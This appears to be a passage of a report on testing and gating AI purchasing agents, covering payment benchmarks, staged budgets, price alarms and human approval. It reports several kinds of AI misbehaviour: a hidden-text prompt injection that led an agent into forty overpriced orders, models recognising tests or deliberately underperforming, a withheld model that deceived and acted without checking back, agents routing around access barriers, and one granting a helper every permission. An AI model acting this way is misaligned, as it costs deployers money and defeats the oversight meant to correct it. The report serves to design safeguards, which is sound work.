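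Dishonest suppliers are a bigger problem because they don't choose their pages at random. If one wording in 10,000 gets past an agent's defences, randomly chosen test pages will almost never contain it, but a supplier who finds that wording can use it on every page. A single page led the manufacturer's agent to place forty bad orders.

Attacks by skilled testers can provide better evidence than many routine tests. In Kaur's example, which uses made-up rates, a testing campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One campaign that fails to break the model provides as much evidence as about 4,400 routine prompts that produce no harm, when testing for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also break 90% of safe models, failing to break this one is no evidence of safety. A provider that advertises its agent's resistance to attack should therefore show that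 the same attacks work on weaker agents and fail on stronger ones.

### Scores from late 2026

The best models now handle small payments well, but others are easy to cheat. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026), 12 models bought data from simulated sellers. The agents had budgets of a few cents and made real transfers in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. They chose the sellers, decided which quotes to check and filed an expense report. In 26 of the 80 payment tasks, the main difficulty was a dishonest seller, who might bill twice for the same data or charge more than the listed price.

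Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed only one of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. For seven of the models, the table compares results on the 27 tasks that tested buying within a budget with results on the 26 that tested resistance to cheating.

| Model | Passed, budget tasks | Passed, dishonest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
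| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74% | 8% |

On the budget tasks alone, the first five models look equally good. But when sellers asked to be paid again for data already bought, Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times, although Anthropic makes both.

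Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so their results can't be used to estimate pass^k. Their samples are also small. GPT-6 Astra passed 26 out of 26, but by the formula for clean runs, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 11%.

An agent can pay correctly for something that wasn't worth buying. On 76 research questions that required the agents to buy live data, Fable 5.2 had the best average, 74 out of 100, and passed 43 questions. GPT-6 Astra averaged 69, but that average doesn't show that it did worst on the questions where it spent the most. When Chen and colleagues weighted each question by what the agent had spent on it, mostly on running the model, GPT-6 Astra earned only about 34% of the credit.

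None of these tests checked whether agents performed as well in real purchasing. Rabanser and colleagues mention agents that failed in use after their makers had judged them capable, including OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. Tests can also contain errors. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had faults such as incorrect answer keys, and models' accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks.

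Bad scores probably predict real performance better than good scores do. A model that pays a duplicate bill in nine out of nine tests is likely to pay duplicates from real suppliers too, but one that refuses all nine times may still fall for a trick the testers didn't think of.

### Agents that notice the test and testers with a stake

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it treated parts of Vending-Bench as an exam. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over to real use, citing experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed.

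This weakens the case for running more tests. Suppose a model decides to behave well whenever a task looks like an evaluation. Its 3,000 clean runs then all follow from one decision, and by Kaur's argument they can't reveal more than that decision does. Making the test hard to recognise, for example by using past orders and real catalogue pages, would help more. The deployer can then compare the agent's conduct in tests with its conduct on real orders that staff supervise closely.

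Agents can also pass a test by exploiting its flaws. Wan and colleagues' grading software passed its automatic checks, but a reviewer then found six ways to make it mark correct work as wrong or wrong work as correct. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to read transcripts for signs of cheating and to close loopholes in their tasks.

It also matters who runs the test, because testers can have an interest in the result. A provider that wants to sell a purchasing agent has a reason to pick an easy test. BlockRun, the company behind *Agent Money Benchmark*, operates the gateway through which the tested models ran. Wan and colleagues used one developer's models to write their tasks and then ranked models from the same family, though another developer's model came first.

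Some outside evaluators now work inside AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

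Such access is most useful for questions about the model itself. The manufacturer's agent also has its own tools, instructions and suppliers, and someone still has to test these together with the model. Public guidance for such tests is only beginning to appear. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for third-party evaluators, recommends test conditions close to real use but leaves tests of agents out of its scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers agents, but its practices are voluntary. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST proposed a method for organisations to build their own evaluations, including evaluations of agents.

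### What an evaluation requirement would have to specify

If a law or contract required only that an agent be "tested for reliability", a provider could comply by running twenty easy orders and publishing pass@5. A useful requirement would have to specify six things, shown here for the blade purchase.

| What to specify | For the manufacturer's agent |
|---|---|
| Task | The whole purchase, from low stock to the delivery check, and the series of orders between two reviews |
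| Environment | The tools, limits and approval rules in actual use, with records that change and tools that sometimes fail |
| Attack set | Hidden text, duplicate bills, inflated quotes and fake suppliers, plus new attacks from skilled testers |
| Number of runs | About 3,000 varied, clean orders to claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 |
| Severity weights | Little for a late delivery, more for a wrong payment, most for an order beyond the agent's authority |
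| Retesting | After any change of model, tools or instructions, and at regular intervals |

The number of orders between reviews matters because the agent has to get all of them right. The manufacturer's agent placed forty orders before the monthly review, so the relevant measure is pass^40. If orders fail independently, an agent that gets 99% of them right has a 67% chance of reaching the review without a failure. An agent that gets 99.9% right has a 96% chance.

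Testing on this scale is not prohibitively expensive. Fable 5.2 spent an average of $2.21 on each research question in *Agent Money Benchmark*. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $6,600, roughly what the manufacturer overpaid on its forty orders. A small manufacturer might be unwilling to pay that much, but a provider could spread the cost over all its customers.

Severity-weighted averages can hide serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average weight of violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.5, therefore scores 0.99, which looks excellent. Partly for this reason, they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit. For purchases, the money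 lost is often a better weight than a three-point scale, although it leaves out harm to suppliers.

Retesting an agent after it changes is the hardest part to get right. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a certificate that lapses when the model changes and loses force over time, with random audits in between. The scheme exists only in theory, and full retests after every small update would be slow. Short retests may be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example where 50 trials are too few to confirm that an agent still passes 85% of the time, and argues that the verdict should then be "inconclusive". *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. A retesting requirement would therefore have to specify what happens while the result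 is uncertain. The cautious choice is to keep the old version in service until the new one passes.

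## What should be shown before an agent is allowed to spend money?

The developer decides whether to release the model, and the deployer decides what budget and permissions to give the purchasing agent that runs on it. Each can set a deployment gate. The developer can test the model in thousands of situations and retrain it. A manufacturer that deploys the agent to buy blades can't retrain the model, but it knows what blades cost and deals with suppliers the developer has never seen.

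### The developer's decision to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

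Both faults would matter in a purchasing agent, which might order $1,200 of blades without asking and then report that someone had approved the order. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. That would have made it attractive to companies that want to delegate their buying, and those companies would have had fewer chances to notice its faults.

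The decision shows that a developer's gate can stop a planned release. It's harder to say how strict the gate is, since OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The rest of the product line also moved on quickly, with OpenAI publishing a safety report on another 6.1 model, Terra, on 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and one on GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

Some of OpenAI's tests do concern spending. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model released in September, describes tests in which its models worked in realistic office software, such as email and sales systems. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the share of runs that ended in what OpenAI calls an unauthorised transaction, which may not match the definition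 in payment law. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions telling the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase.

| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Sol made unauthorised transactions more than five times as often as Astra without the policy, but less than twice as often with it. A deployer that changes the default instructions could therefore lose much of the safety it attributed to the model. These rates don't predict how often an agent would go wrong on ordinary orders, which are easier. But even with the policy, Astra would have an 83% chance of making at least one unauthorised transaction in forty independent tasks as hard as these.

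OpenAI also reports prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan, including some attempts to trigger unauthorised payments. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A dishonest supplier can rewrite its catalogue page as often as it likes, so the success rate over many attempts is more relevant than the rate for a single attempt.

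OpenAI's published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous deal with much larger harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the capabilities the company tracks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's AI Act, covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the news site TensorFeed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A rigged page would have to cheat about 150,000 manufacturers out of $6,700 each to cost $1 billion, and even that loss might not count, because overpaying doesn't damage property.

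The workplace tests also leave out a lot of commercial conduct. Their categories include unauthorised transactions and leaked data, but not overpaying, favouring one seller or fixing prices. OpenAI's deception tests cover the model's statements to its users, for instance whether they disclose that its search tool is broken. A model could pass these tests and still invent a rival quote to get a discount from a supplier. A manufacturer that cares about these behaviours has to run its own tests for them.

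### Giving the agent a budget in stages

A deployer can start with tests that risk no money and give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. The table shows one such design for the manufacturer, assuming it places about forty orders a month. A serious error here means the wrong goods, the wrong payee, an order outside the rules, or a price more than 10% above the market. The figures are illustrative, and a company that buys aircraft parts would want stricter ones.

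| Stage | Evidence needed to start | What the agent may do | Monitoring | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past orders | The developer's test results for this exact model, and written purchasing rules | Work on copies of old records and pages | Staff examine each choice that differs from the original purchase | A failed replay means repairs and a rerun on new cases |
| Working alongside staff | At most one serious error in 480 past orders, and no success for planted attacks | Read live pages and draft orders, with no means to send or pay | Staff buy as usual and compare the results weekly | Any serious error |
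| Small reversible purchases | 120 drafts with no serious error | Spend $200 an order and $1,000 a week, with approved suppliers that accept returns | Someone checks each order before the return period ends | Any serious error |
| Wider limits | 60 small purchases with no serious error | Spend $1,000 an order and $10,000 between reviews | Software checks prices and suppliers, and staff review each $10,000 | A confirmed overpayment, or any change of model, tools or instructions |

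OpenAI uses a form of replay before it releases models. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model produce that turn. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses, so nothing the model did had real effects. Astra's runs drew 34 flags for serious misconduct, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI found that the method improved its estimates of risk and made models less likely to recognise a test. The simulation wasn't perfect. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

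The manufacturer's records for one year contain about 480 orders. If the agent makes at most one serious error on them, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar orders is below 1%. Most past suppliers were presumably honest, so the test also needs planted attacks. If the agent chooses a cheaper supplier that the staff had overlooked, the tester should count that in its favour, because the staff's original choice isn't always right.

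Replaying past purchases can't show how the agent handles current prices or suppliers' replies to new questions. Having the agent work alongside staff tests this, although 120 drafts without an error only rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%. Staff should make their own choice before they see the agent's, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

The limits on an agent that can pay have to hold even if it looks for a way around them. In one test, OpenAI checked whether models would respect a barrier such as an access-denied message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried another route in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A purchasing agent that can't send a $600 order might similarly split it into three $200 orders. The weekly cap limits the damage, and software can total same-day orders to one supplier.

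Clear instructions help too. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hacking exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because some attacks still occurred, the payment system should enforce the spending limits, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. In one of OpenAI's replays, an employee asked Astra to set up an automatic helper for checking code, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval of individual actions.

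Rollback works differently for purchases than for software, because the manufacturer can't unsend an order the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a program. It can block the agent's payment token, cancel whatever orders suppliers will let it cancel, return goods while there's time, and put the agent back on the previous stage's limits. Blocking the token comes first, because the agent could keep buying during the other steps.

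How quickly people notice a problem also matters. Before Astra's release, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks and added more monitoring, which now alerts people who can stop the work. For the manufacturer, weekly reviews help only if the agent buys at a steady pace. If it places all forty orders in one night, only an automatic limit will stop it in time.

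### Which limits would have caught the forty orders?

The manufacturer's agent stayed within its $1,000 limit on every order and still overpaid by about $6,700. The next table compares that limit with others. Its assumptions are that an honest order costs $833 on average and that honest prices vary around the market price with a standard deviation of 6%. Each review or false alarm costs $25, for half an hour of a buyer's time at $50 an hour. A further, optimistic assumption is that a buyer who looks at the problem will recognise it.

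| Limit or alarm | When it stops the agent | Overpaid by then | Checking cost in an honest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per order | Never | $6,700 | $0 |
| $10,000 of spending between reviews | After 10 orders | $1,700 | $83 |
| Price more than 5% above market | Almost always at the first order | $1 on average | $202 |
| Price more than 10% above market | Usually at the first order | $8 on average | $48 |
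| Price more than 15% above market | At the first order in four cases out of five | $42 on average | $6 |
| Average of ten prices more than 5% above market | After 10 orders | $1,700 | Less than $1 |
| Eight orders in a row to one supplier | Before the eighth order | $1,200 | $3 |

Like a weekly review, the cumulative limit makes someone check on the agent, but it is triggered by total spending instead of time. If the agent placed all forty orders in one night, the limit would still stop it after ten. The person checking has to find any problem, and will have to look about three times a month even when nothing is wrong.

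The price checks catch the problem soonest, because they hold the order before it goes out. If the alarm is set at 5%, the buyer has to examine about eight honest orders a month and may stop taking the alarms seriously. At 15%, a false alarm comes about once every four months, but a supplier has more room to overcharge. The 15% alarm would flag only about 12% of orders with an 8% mark-up, and a reviewer might dismiss those as chance. A deployer can also check the average of ten prices at little expense, which would reveal the same mark-up 94% of the time because chance variations largely cancel out.

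At the 10% level, the alarm costs about $570 a year, so it pays for itself if the manufacturer expects a rigged page like this one more often than about once in eleven years. If one false alarm in twenty delays an urgent order, stops a machine and costs $2,000 in lost production, the yearly cost rises to about $2,900. The alarm then pays for itself only if such a page turns up at least about once every two years. Routing urgent orders to a person who can release them within the hour could avoid most of the cost of delays.

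The price check also needs a market price that the supplier can't influence. The hidden text made the agent ignore the rival supplier, so an agent asked to check its own order would compare the price with the same incomplete set of quotes. Past invoices or quotes collected by separate software are safer.

The supplier alarm is cheap only if two suppliers normally win equally often. If one honest supplier wins 80% of orders because it's better, it will win eight in a row more than once a month, and the alarm's cost rises to about $31. The alarm works best as a prompt to ask why the rival has disappeared.

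Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions for deciding whether software can enforce a rule while an agent is working. Can the software detect the event before it happens? Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically? Can the software step in early enough without defeating the task? Will the records later show whether the rule held? A price limit passes if there's a reliable market price, while a rule about treating suppliers fairly is too vague to pass the second question. The check also has to happen when the order goes out. If the software checks the supplier list only when the agent starts searching, the agent could still send the order to a supplier who isn't on it.

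### Letting test results set the limits

In the staged design, the deployer chooses each limit. The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy, Baxi's proposal for expiring certificates, would instead use a formula to set an agent's permissions from its test scores. The permissions have five levels, each with more risk and a higher budget than the last: small pre-approved tasks, contracts with verified objectives, independent contracting, delegation to other agents, and changes to the agent itself.

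Three scores between 0 and 1 decide the level, or tier. Constraint compliance (CC) measures how well the agent follows instructions when the text is compressed, and uses its worst result. Epistemic robustness (ER) measures how well it holds to the facts and rejects invented ones under questioning. Behavioural alignment (AS) measures how it responds to conflicting facts and false authority in ethical dilemmas. Each score earns a tier of its own, and the agent gets the lowest of the three:

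tier = min(g₁(CC), g₂(ER), g₃(AS))

where gᵢ(x) is the highest tier whose threshold x reaches. Suppose the thresholds for tiers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60 earns tiers 3, 3 and 1, so it gets tier 1. Its average score of 0.82 would have put it in tier 2.

Scores decay with age, so after time t each counts as e^(−λt) times its original value, where λ sets the rate of decay. With λ at 0.05 a month, an agent whose lowest score is 0.80 drops from tier 2 to tier 1 after a little under three months unless it passes a new test. Agents are also audited at random between tests. At each step, the chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−μt), where t is now the time since the last audit and μ is larger for higher tiers. With μ at 0.1 a week, the chance is about 10% after one week and 33% after four. An agent can delegate a job only to another agent that itself holds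 the required tier, and it remains liable for that agent's breaches.

Judging a purchasing agent by its lowest score makes sense because an average would hide a weakness that suppliers could exploit on every order. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, handled budgets perfectly but failed most tests with dishonest sellers.

The evidence for the three scores is thinner, and none of the three tests involves buying anything. Baxi argues that capability doesn't predict robustness, partly because an earlier test of nine models found almost no correlation between model size and epistemic robustness (r = 0.083). But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a strong correlation is still possible.

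There are also errors in the mathematics. The printed formula for epistemic robustness adds the rate at which an agent accepts invented facts, so a more gullible agent scores higher. Baxi notes that the calculation in practice corrects this by using 1 minus that rate. A more serious error affects the theorem that the average safety of the economy can't fall as more agents join. The average weights each agent's lowest score by the money it has at stake. If the only agent has a score of 0.9 and $10,000 at stake, the average is 0.9. When a second agent joins with a score of 0.6 and $1,000 at stake, the average falls to about 0.87. The proof includes the positive amount the new agent adds to the numerator but omits the money it adds to the denominator.

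Baxi also proves that an agent's exposure can't exceed the budget for its tier, but exposure covers only the penalties on open contracts. If each of the manufacturer's forty orders had closed before the next began, a $1,000 ceiling would have allowed them all. Overpaying wouldn't count as a breach either, unless the contract included a price rule. A ceiling on total spending since the last review would fix much of this.

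A third theorem states that agents profit more from becoming robust than from becoming capable. This follows directly from the model's assumption that an agent's income depends on its tier, not on whether it does the work well. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive weakens when most available work is in the lowest tier, which may well be true of agent purchasing today. The scheme also accepts only tasks that software can check. A blade order qualifies if the contract states the part number, price and delivery date, but booking a family holiday probably doesn't.

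Someone would also have to set the thresholds. Baxi expects companies to lobby a central authority that sets them, agents to manipulate a vote on them, and developers to game a formula that sets them automatically. A single manufacturer avoids most of this by setting thresholds for its own agent. It can also use the lowest-score rule and the expiry dates without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.

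### Are the gates worth the delay?

Companies that want to use agents object that gates hold back useful products and turn into paperwork. Gates do cause delays. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company had put off GPT-6 Astra by some weeks, partly to make sure it was safe. After GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, seven weeks passed before OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2. For a developer whose models may reach millions of people, a delay of a few weeks seems worth accepting to find out that a model deceives its users.

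The answer is less obvious for a small deployer. Suppose the agent would save a buyer twenty minutes on each of forty orders a month, or about $670 a month. Running it alongside staff for three months and then limiting it to small purchases for another three would cost about $4,000 in lost savings. Replaying 480 orders might add about $1,100, at Claude Fable 5.2's benchmark cost of $2.21 a run. The total would be about $5,100, to guard against a $6,700 loss that may never happen.

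Six months is therefore too long if the rigged page is the manufacturer's only worry. With a price check and a cumulative limit, one month alongside staff might be enough for standard, returnable blades. A longer trial makes sense for custom parts or long contracts, where a mistake costs more and is harder to undo. Providers could also shorten the early stages by running replays for many customers and sharing the results, so that each deployer only has to test its own suppliers and rules.

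The complaint about paperwork is fair when a gate is only a form, because a manager can sign a statement that the agent "has passed appropriate testing" without anyone having tried to fool it. A deployer can test its gates by planting failures. Once a quarter, someone shows the agent a rigged page with a quote 20% above the market price and checks whether the system holds the order. If the order goes through, the agent goes back to small purchases until someone has found out why.

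## Does human approval of each purchase solve the problem?

A deployer that doesn't trust its agent to spend money alone can have a person approve every purchase. The person approves just before the agent sends the order, which is the first step that is hard to undo, so they can still stop a mistake at no cost. Approval also creates clear evidence of consent, because someone saw the item and price and agreed. This suits existing payment law, where the question is usually whether the account holder consented to a particular payment.

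OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with a requirement that a person approve each purchase. Bank of America told CNBC in October 2026 that a person should also approve money leaving a bank account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Banks also have a commercial reason for caution, since agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more.

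Wagman argues that approval of every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because it reduces the agent to a faster checkout. An agent that must wait for its user also can't accept an offer that expires overnight. For the manufacturer, though, a quick approval takes little time. If the agent saves a buyer twenty minutes per order, reading a short request for sixteen seconds uses about 1% of the time saved. Checking the order properly would mean collecting the quotes again, which could take most of the twenty minutes. The case for approval therefore depends on how much people notice at a glance. If they notice little, approval could even hurt the buyer, because it would be hard to argue later that nobody consented to an overpriced order.

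### Do people catch mistakes when they approve?

People tend to rely too much on automated systems and to discount evidence that contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to follow its wrong advice. The report adds that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

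In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests involving email, shared documents and procurement. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a rule the user had set. In the main example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but hidden text leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into the file. The agent's request to send the file to an approved auditor then looks harmless.

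People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55% of the bad requests and refused 8% of the good ones, taking a median of 16 seconds. Another group saw the user's original instruction and a summary of how earlier steps had led to the request. They approved 24% of the bad requests and refused 14% of the good ones, taking a median of 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. It is uncertain whether the summary worked better than a plain log of the same facts.

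These volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests were bad. A buyer who sees a bad order once a year will probably be less alert.

People also approve small purchases that nobody requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. About a third approved $12 travel insurance, and about a third approved a $25 lounge pass.

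Deception like that of the rigged catalogue page seems much harder to spot. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents they had secretly compromised. In a travel task, a tampered tool made the agent inflate one company's price to steer the user towards another. Only 7.9% of participants noticed anything odd after a general warning at the start, and 15% did when an alert interrupted them. In a web search task, where mistakes were easier to check, the same alert raised the figure from 9.8% to 50%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the finding that few people noticed. The participants were also using an agent's advice, which isn't quite the same as approving a payment.

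Repetition makes people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check caught 89%. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making the automated check the default. A computer command is also harder to read than an order for blades, but a buyer with forty similar orders a month could easily become less careful too.

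Some people stop answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Other people may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found this to be common in a preliminary study of twelve AI users.

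### What approval is worth on the forty orders

The next table applies these catch rates to the manufacturer's forty overpriced orders, which cost it about $6,700 too much. As in the comparison of spending limits, the buyer's time costs $50 an hour and each good order refused by mistake costs $25. The second-to-last column assumes that the buyer judges each order separately and that the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the rest. The last column assumes that the buyer reaches the same verdict on all forty because they look alike.

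| What the buyer sees | Bad orders caught | Cost in an honest month | Average overpayment, judged afresh | Average overpayment, judged alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 45% | $92 | $200 | $3,700 |
| Original instruction and summary of earlier steps | 76% | $160 | $50 | $1,600 |
| Short prompt, with the problem as hard to see as in the travel task | 8% | $92 | $1,900 | $6,100 |

Reading forty short prompts takes about eleven minutes, which costs $9. Refusing good orders costs the other $83. A real buyer who rarely sees a bad order would probably refuse fewer good ones but also catch fewer bad ones.

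The last row probably comes closest to the manufacturer's case, because the approval screen wouldn't show the quote the agent ignored. The buyer would also have little reason to question the tenth order after approving nine like it. If the buyer judges all forty orders the same way, approval reduces the average loss by only about $530. Approval costs $1,100 a year, so it would pay for itself only if a rigged page turned up about twice a year. The automatic alarm for prices more than 10% above market costs half as much and usually stops the first order.

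This calculation covers only one kind of failure, and human approval can catch others. A human buyer may know that the factory is about to replace its cutting machine, which would make the blades useless. Software that checks prices and suppliers wouldn't detect that problem.

### Asking at a better moment

Approval just before payment comes after the agent has made its most important choices. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), users who supervised web agents were frustrated that the agent chose among valid options without consulting them, even though it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order. The manufacturer could instead ask for approval after the comparison and show the buyer which suppliers the agent had considered and which had dropped out since last month. Separate software should produce that list, as with the price check.

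*When Should Users Check?* (2025) gives some support for earlier checks. In its experiment, 48 people corrected agents' mistakes either at chosen points during a task or only at the end. Checking during the task cut completion time by about 14%, because people caught errors before the agent had built on them, and 81% preferred it.

People may also review a plan more carefully than a single request. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans their agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A monthly buying plan with expected suppliers, quantities and prices would give the manufacturer's buyer one document to read closely. Software could then hold any order that departed from the plan.

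### Which purchases should a person approve?

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how much to review. Let a be the share of orders that the agent places without review, c the cost of reviewing one order, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed order. A further number, β, measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed orders. The average cost per order is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

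and it is lowest when a = (c − h) / (2βh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. If β is 1.5 and the harm is 30% of the review cost, the agent should place 78% of orders without review. If the harm is 80% of the review cost, it should place only 8% that way. Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every bad order. If they miss a share m of them, the best value of a becomes (c − (1 − m)h) / (2βh). At the short prompt's 55% miss rate, the agent in the first example should place 96% of orders without review instead of 78%. When reviewers miss more bad orders, fewer orders are worth reviewing, so it matters more which ones are reviewed.

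The table compares five rules for choosing those orders. It assumes that the manufacturer already uses the supplier with the rigged page and can return the blades.

| Rule | What it can catch | Effect on the forty orders | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $1,000 | Single large mistakes | None | Repeated small losses, and large orders split into small ones |
| Approval if the order is hard to undo | Nonrefundable bookings, custom parts | None | Overpriced goods that nobody thinks to return |
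| Approval for a new supplier or new bank details | Fake shops, payments to invented accounts | None | Known suppliers that overcharge or rig their pages |
| Careful review of one order in ten, chosen at random after purchase | Repeated errors | Stops them after about ten orders and $1,600 | Nine out of ten one-off errors |
| One-day delay before an order becomes binding | Mistakes that someone notices quickly | None, unless someone looks | Anything nobody has a reason to check |

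Only sampling would have caught the forty orders. Four half-hour reviews a month cost about $100, roughly the same as approving every order from a short prompt. The buyer has time to collect independent quotes during a review, but it comes too late to prevent a loss on the order being reviewed. Sampling therefore suits frequent purchases that can be returned, while rare, irreversible purchases need approval beforehand.

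Rules based on amount and reversibility work well together. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a procurement agent that wants to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier. The order is irreversible and above a $10,000 threshold, so the agent passes it to a manager. In this design the agent works out which rules apply, which is less safe than enforcing them outside the model. Wagman suggests the instruction "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". This would have given the family in the holiday example a chance to notice that their flights were for the wrong weekend, but it might not have helped with the distant hotel if the booking was refundable.

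A manufacturer with stable suppliers would rarely have to approve a new one, so the buyer could take the time to phone the new supplier on a number from an independent source. But one careless approval puts a dishonest supplier on the approved list, and later orders from it go through without questions.

A cooling-off period helps most when the user discovers a mistake in the instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent closes the deal above the new limit because it checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation. A cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel, but the marketplace or seller would have to agree to it, and urgent orders would need an exception.

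Being asked less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 unrequested ones. Users approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% when they had to approve everything. A third group set standing rules beforehand, and 31 of its 35 members chose to be asked about spending. When asked, 61% approved the travel insurance and 61% the lounge pass. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, too short to show whether fewer requests would prevent fatigue over months. But each request should at least include the reason the software held the order, for example "this supplier's bank details changed yesterday".

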